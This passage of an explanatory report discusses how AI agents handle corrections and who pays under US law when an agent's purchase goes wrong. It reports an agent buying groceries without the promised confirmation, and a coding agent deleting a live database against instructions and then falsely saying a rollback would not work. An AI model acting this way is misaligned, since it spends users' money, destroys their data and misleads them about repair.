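All three courses become much worse, but their order stays the same. An agent that often loses track of later messages is therefore a poor choice whichever course it takes. This weakness is another reason to infer preferences from the user's records, which the agent can read before it starts.

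*Intent Mismatch* recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting what the user had said into a clearer input. After a correction, an agent could similarly combine the original request and all later changes into one instruction, then start again from that. The traveller could check the new instruction before the agent books anything.

Starting again wastes work, but often not much. The timing study counted actions that agents took before the message arrived and that didn't appear in runs with full instructions. On office tasks, the share of wasted actions rose from zero at the 10% mark to 21.7% at the 90% mark. On tool-use tasks, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. On coding tasks, the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These are upper limits, since an agent that explores a database may learn something useful even if it takes a longer route.

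Computing for all 6,348 runs cost about $4,200, or 66 cents each. For a task that only produces a file or a draft, the main burden of a second attempt is therefore usually the user's time in explaining the problem and checking the new result. For a purchase, the lost money can matter far more.

### An unwanted purchase and a deleted database

In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen for delivery without his approval and charged $31.43 to his credit card. OpenAI had said that Operator would get the user's confirmation before a purchase, so Fowler had little reason to add "but don't buy them". He could have answered a confirmation question in seconds, while groceries already on their way are hard to return.

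A more serious case in July 2025 was easier to repair. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent not to make changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

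Lemkin had stated his constraint, so a clarifying question wouldn't have helped. His case is relevant to repair because a user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Software that offers an undo should therefore tell the user directly what she can restore, instead of leaving that to the agent that made the mistake.

### Who pays under American law

If an agent makes a bad purchase, the user may have to bear the loss even if she notices immediately. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, explains how who bears the loss depends on the payment method.

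| Payment | What happens if the agent exceeds its authority |
|---|---|
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | The user is liable unless she has told the bank that the agent no longer has authority |
| Credit card | The payment arguably counts as authorized, but the user can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed |
| Wire transfer or business payment | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith |

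For debit cards, the *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an official interpretation by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), makes a consumer "fully liable" when she gives someone access to her account and that person exceeds the authority she granted. The comment gives a family member and a co-worker as examples and doesn't mention AI. Goodwin applies the same principle to a user who gives her credentials to an agent.

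American law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized payments. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives typical limits of $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other transfers. But these limits don't help a user if the law treats the agent's purchase as authorized.

The traveller has more recourse if she paid by credit card. Goodwin explains that when a dispute succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss in practice. But an airline that issues exactly the ticket the agent ordered has a good argument that it delivered what it agreed to, even if she dislikes the connection.

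Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* states that, from 24 November 2026, the bank may treat requests through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that large banks are telling customers they must deal with an agent's mistakes themselves. Some banks also limit the damage an agent can do. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), outside agents can see customers' accounts at big American banks but can't move money on their own.

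### Protection for purchases by agents

American Express plans to cover some of these losses. In April 2026, it announced protection for purchases by AI agents registered with the company. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering such protection, but the company's *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future service.

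Under the planned terms, the agent must send American Express a record of what the cardholder wanted, and she must have confirmed that record. If the purchase doesn't match it, she must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express can then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. It may refuse a claim if the request was subjective or impossible to verify, for example if she asked for the "best" item or a "really nice" one.

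These terms would help if the traveller had confirmed "not through Frankfurt" and the agent booked Frankfurt anyway. They probably wouldn't help with a constraint she discovers afterwards, because the purchase matches everything in the record. Better payment records have the same limitation. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment system that can show what information each party saw, but doesn't help users when an agent buys something they didn't approve. A bank may have even less information, since it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

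A user might instead make a claim against the company that provides the agent. In Goodwin's example, which is close to the Hamburg trip, an agent books a flight that meets all of the user's stated conditions but leaves her one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. According to Goodwin, American statutes don't settle such disputes, so the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

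That argument is stronger for a connection nobody could make than for one the traveller finds too risky. It would hardly work for the airport, since a provider can't be expected to know about a private dislike. A user who discovers an unusual preference after a purchase therefore has the weakest claim to compensation and may depend entirely on the seller's refund policy.

Goodwin advises providers to have the agent ask for confirmation before unusual or expensive purchases, and show users the refund terms before it completes a purchase. Reviewing the terms every time would reduce the risk but make the service less attractive. Approval can also shift the loss to the user. If the traveller approves an itinerary that clearly shows the 40-minute connection, she will find it harder to argue later that the agent exceeded its authority. The agent should therefore point out the short connection and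 the refund terms when it asks her to approve the booking.
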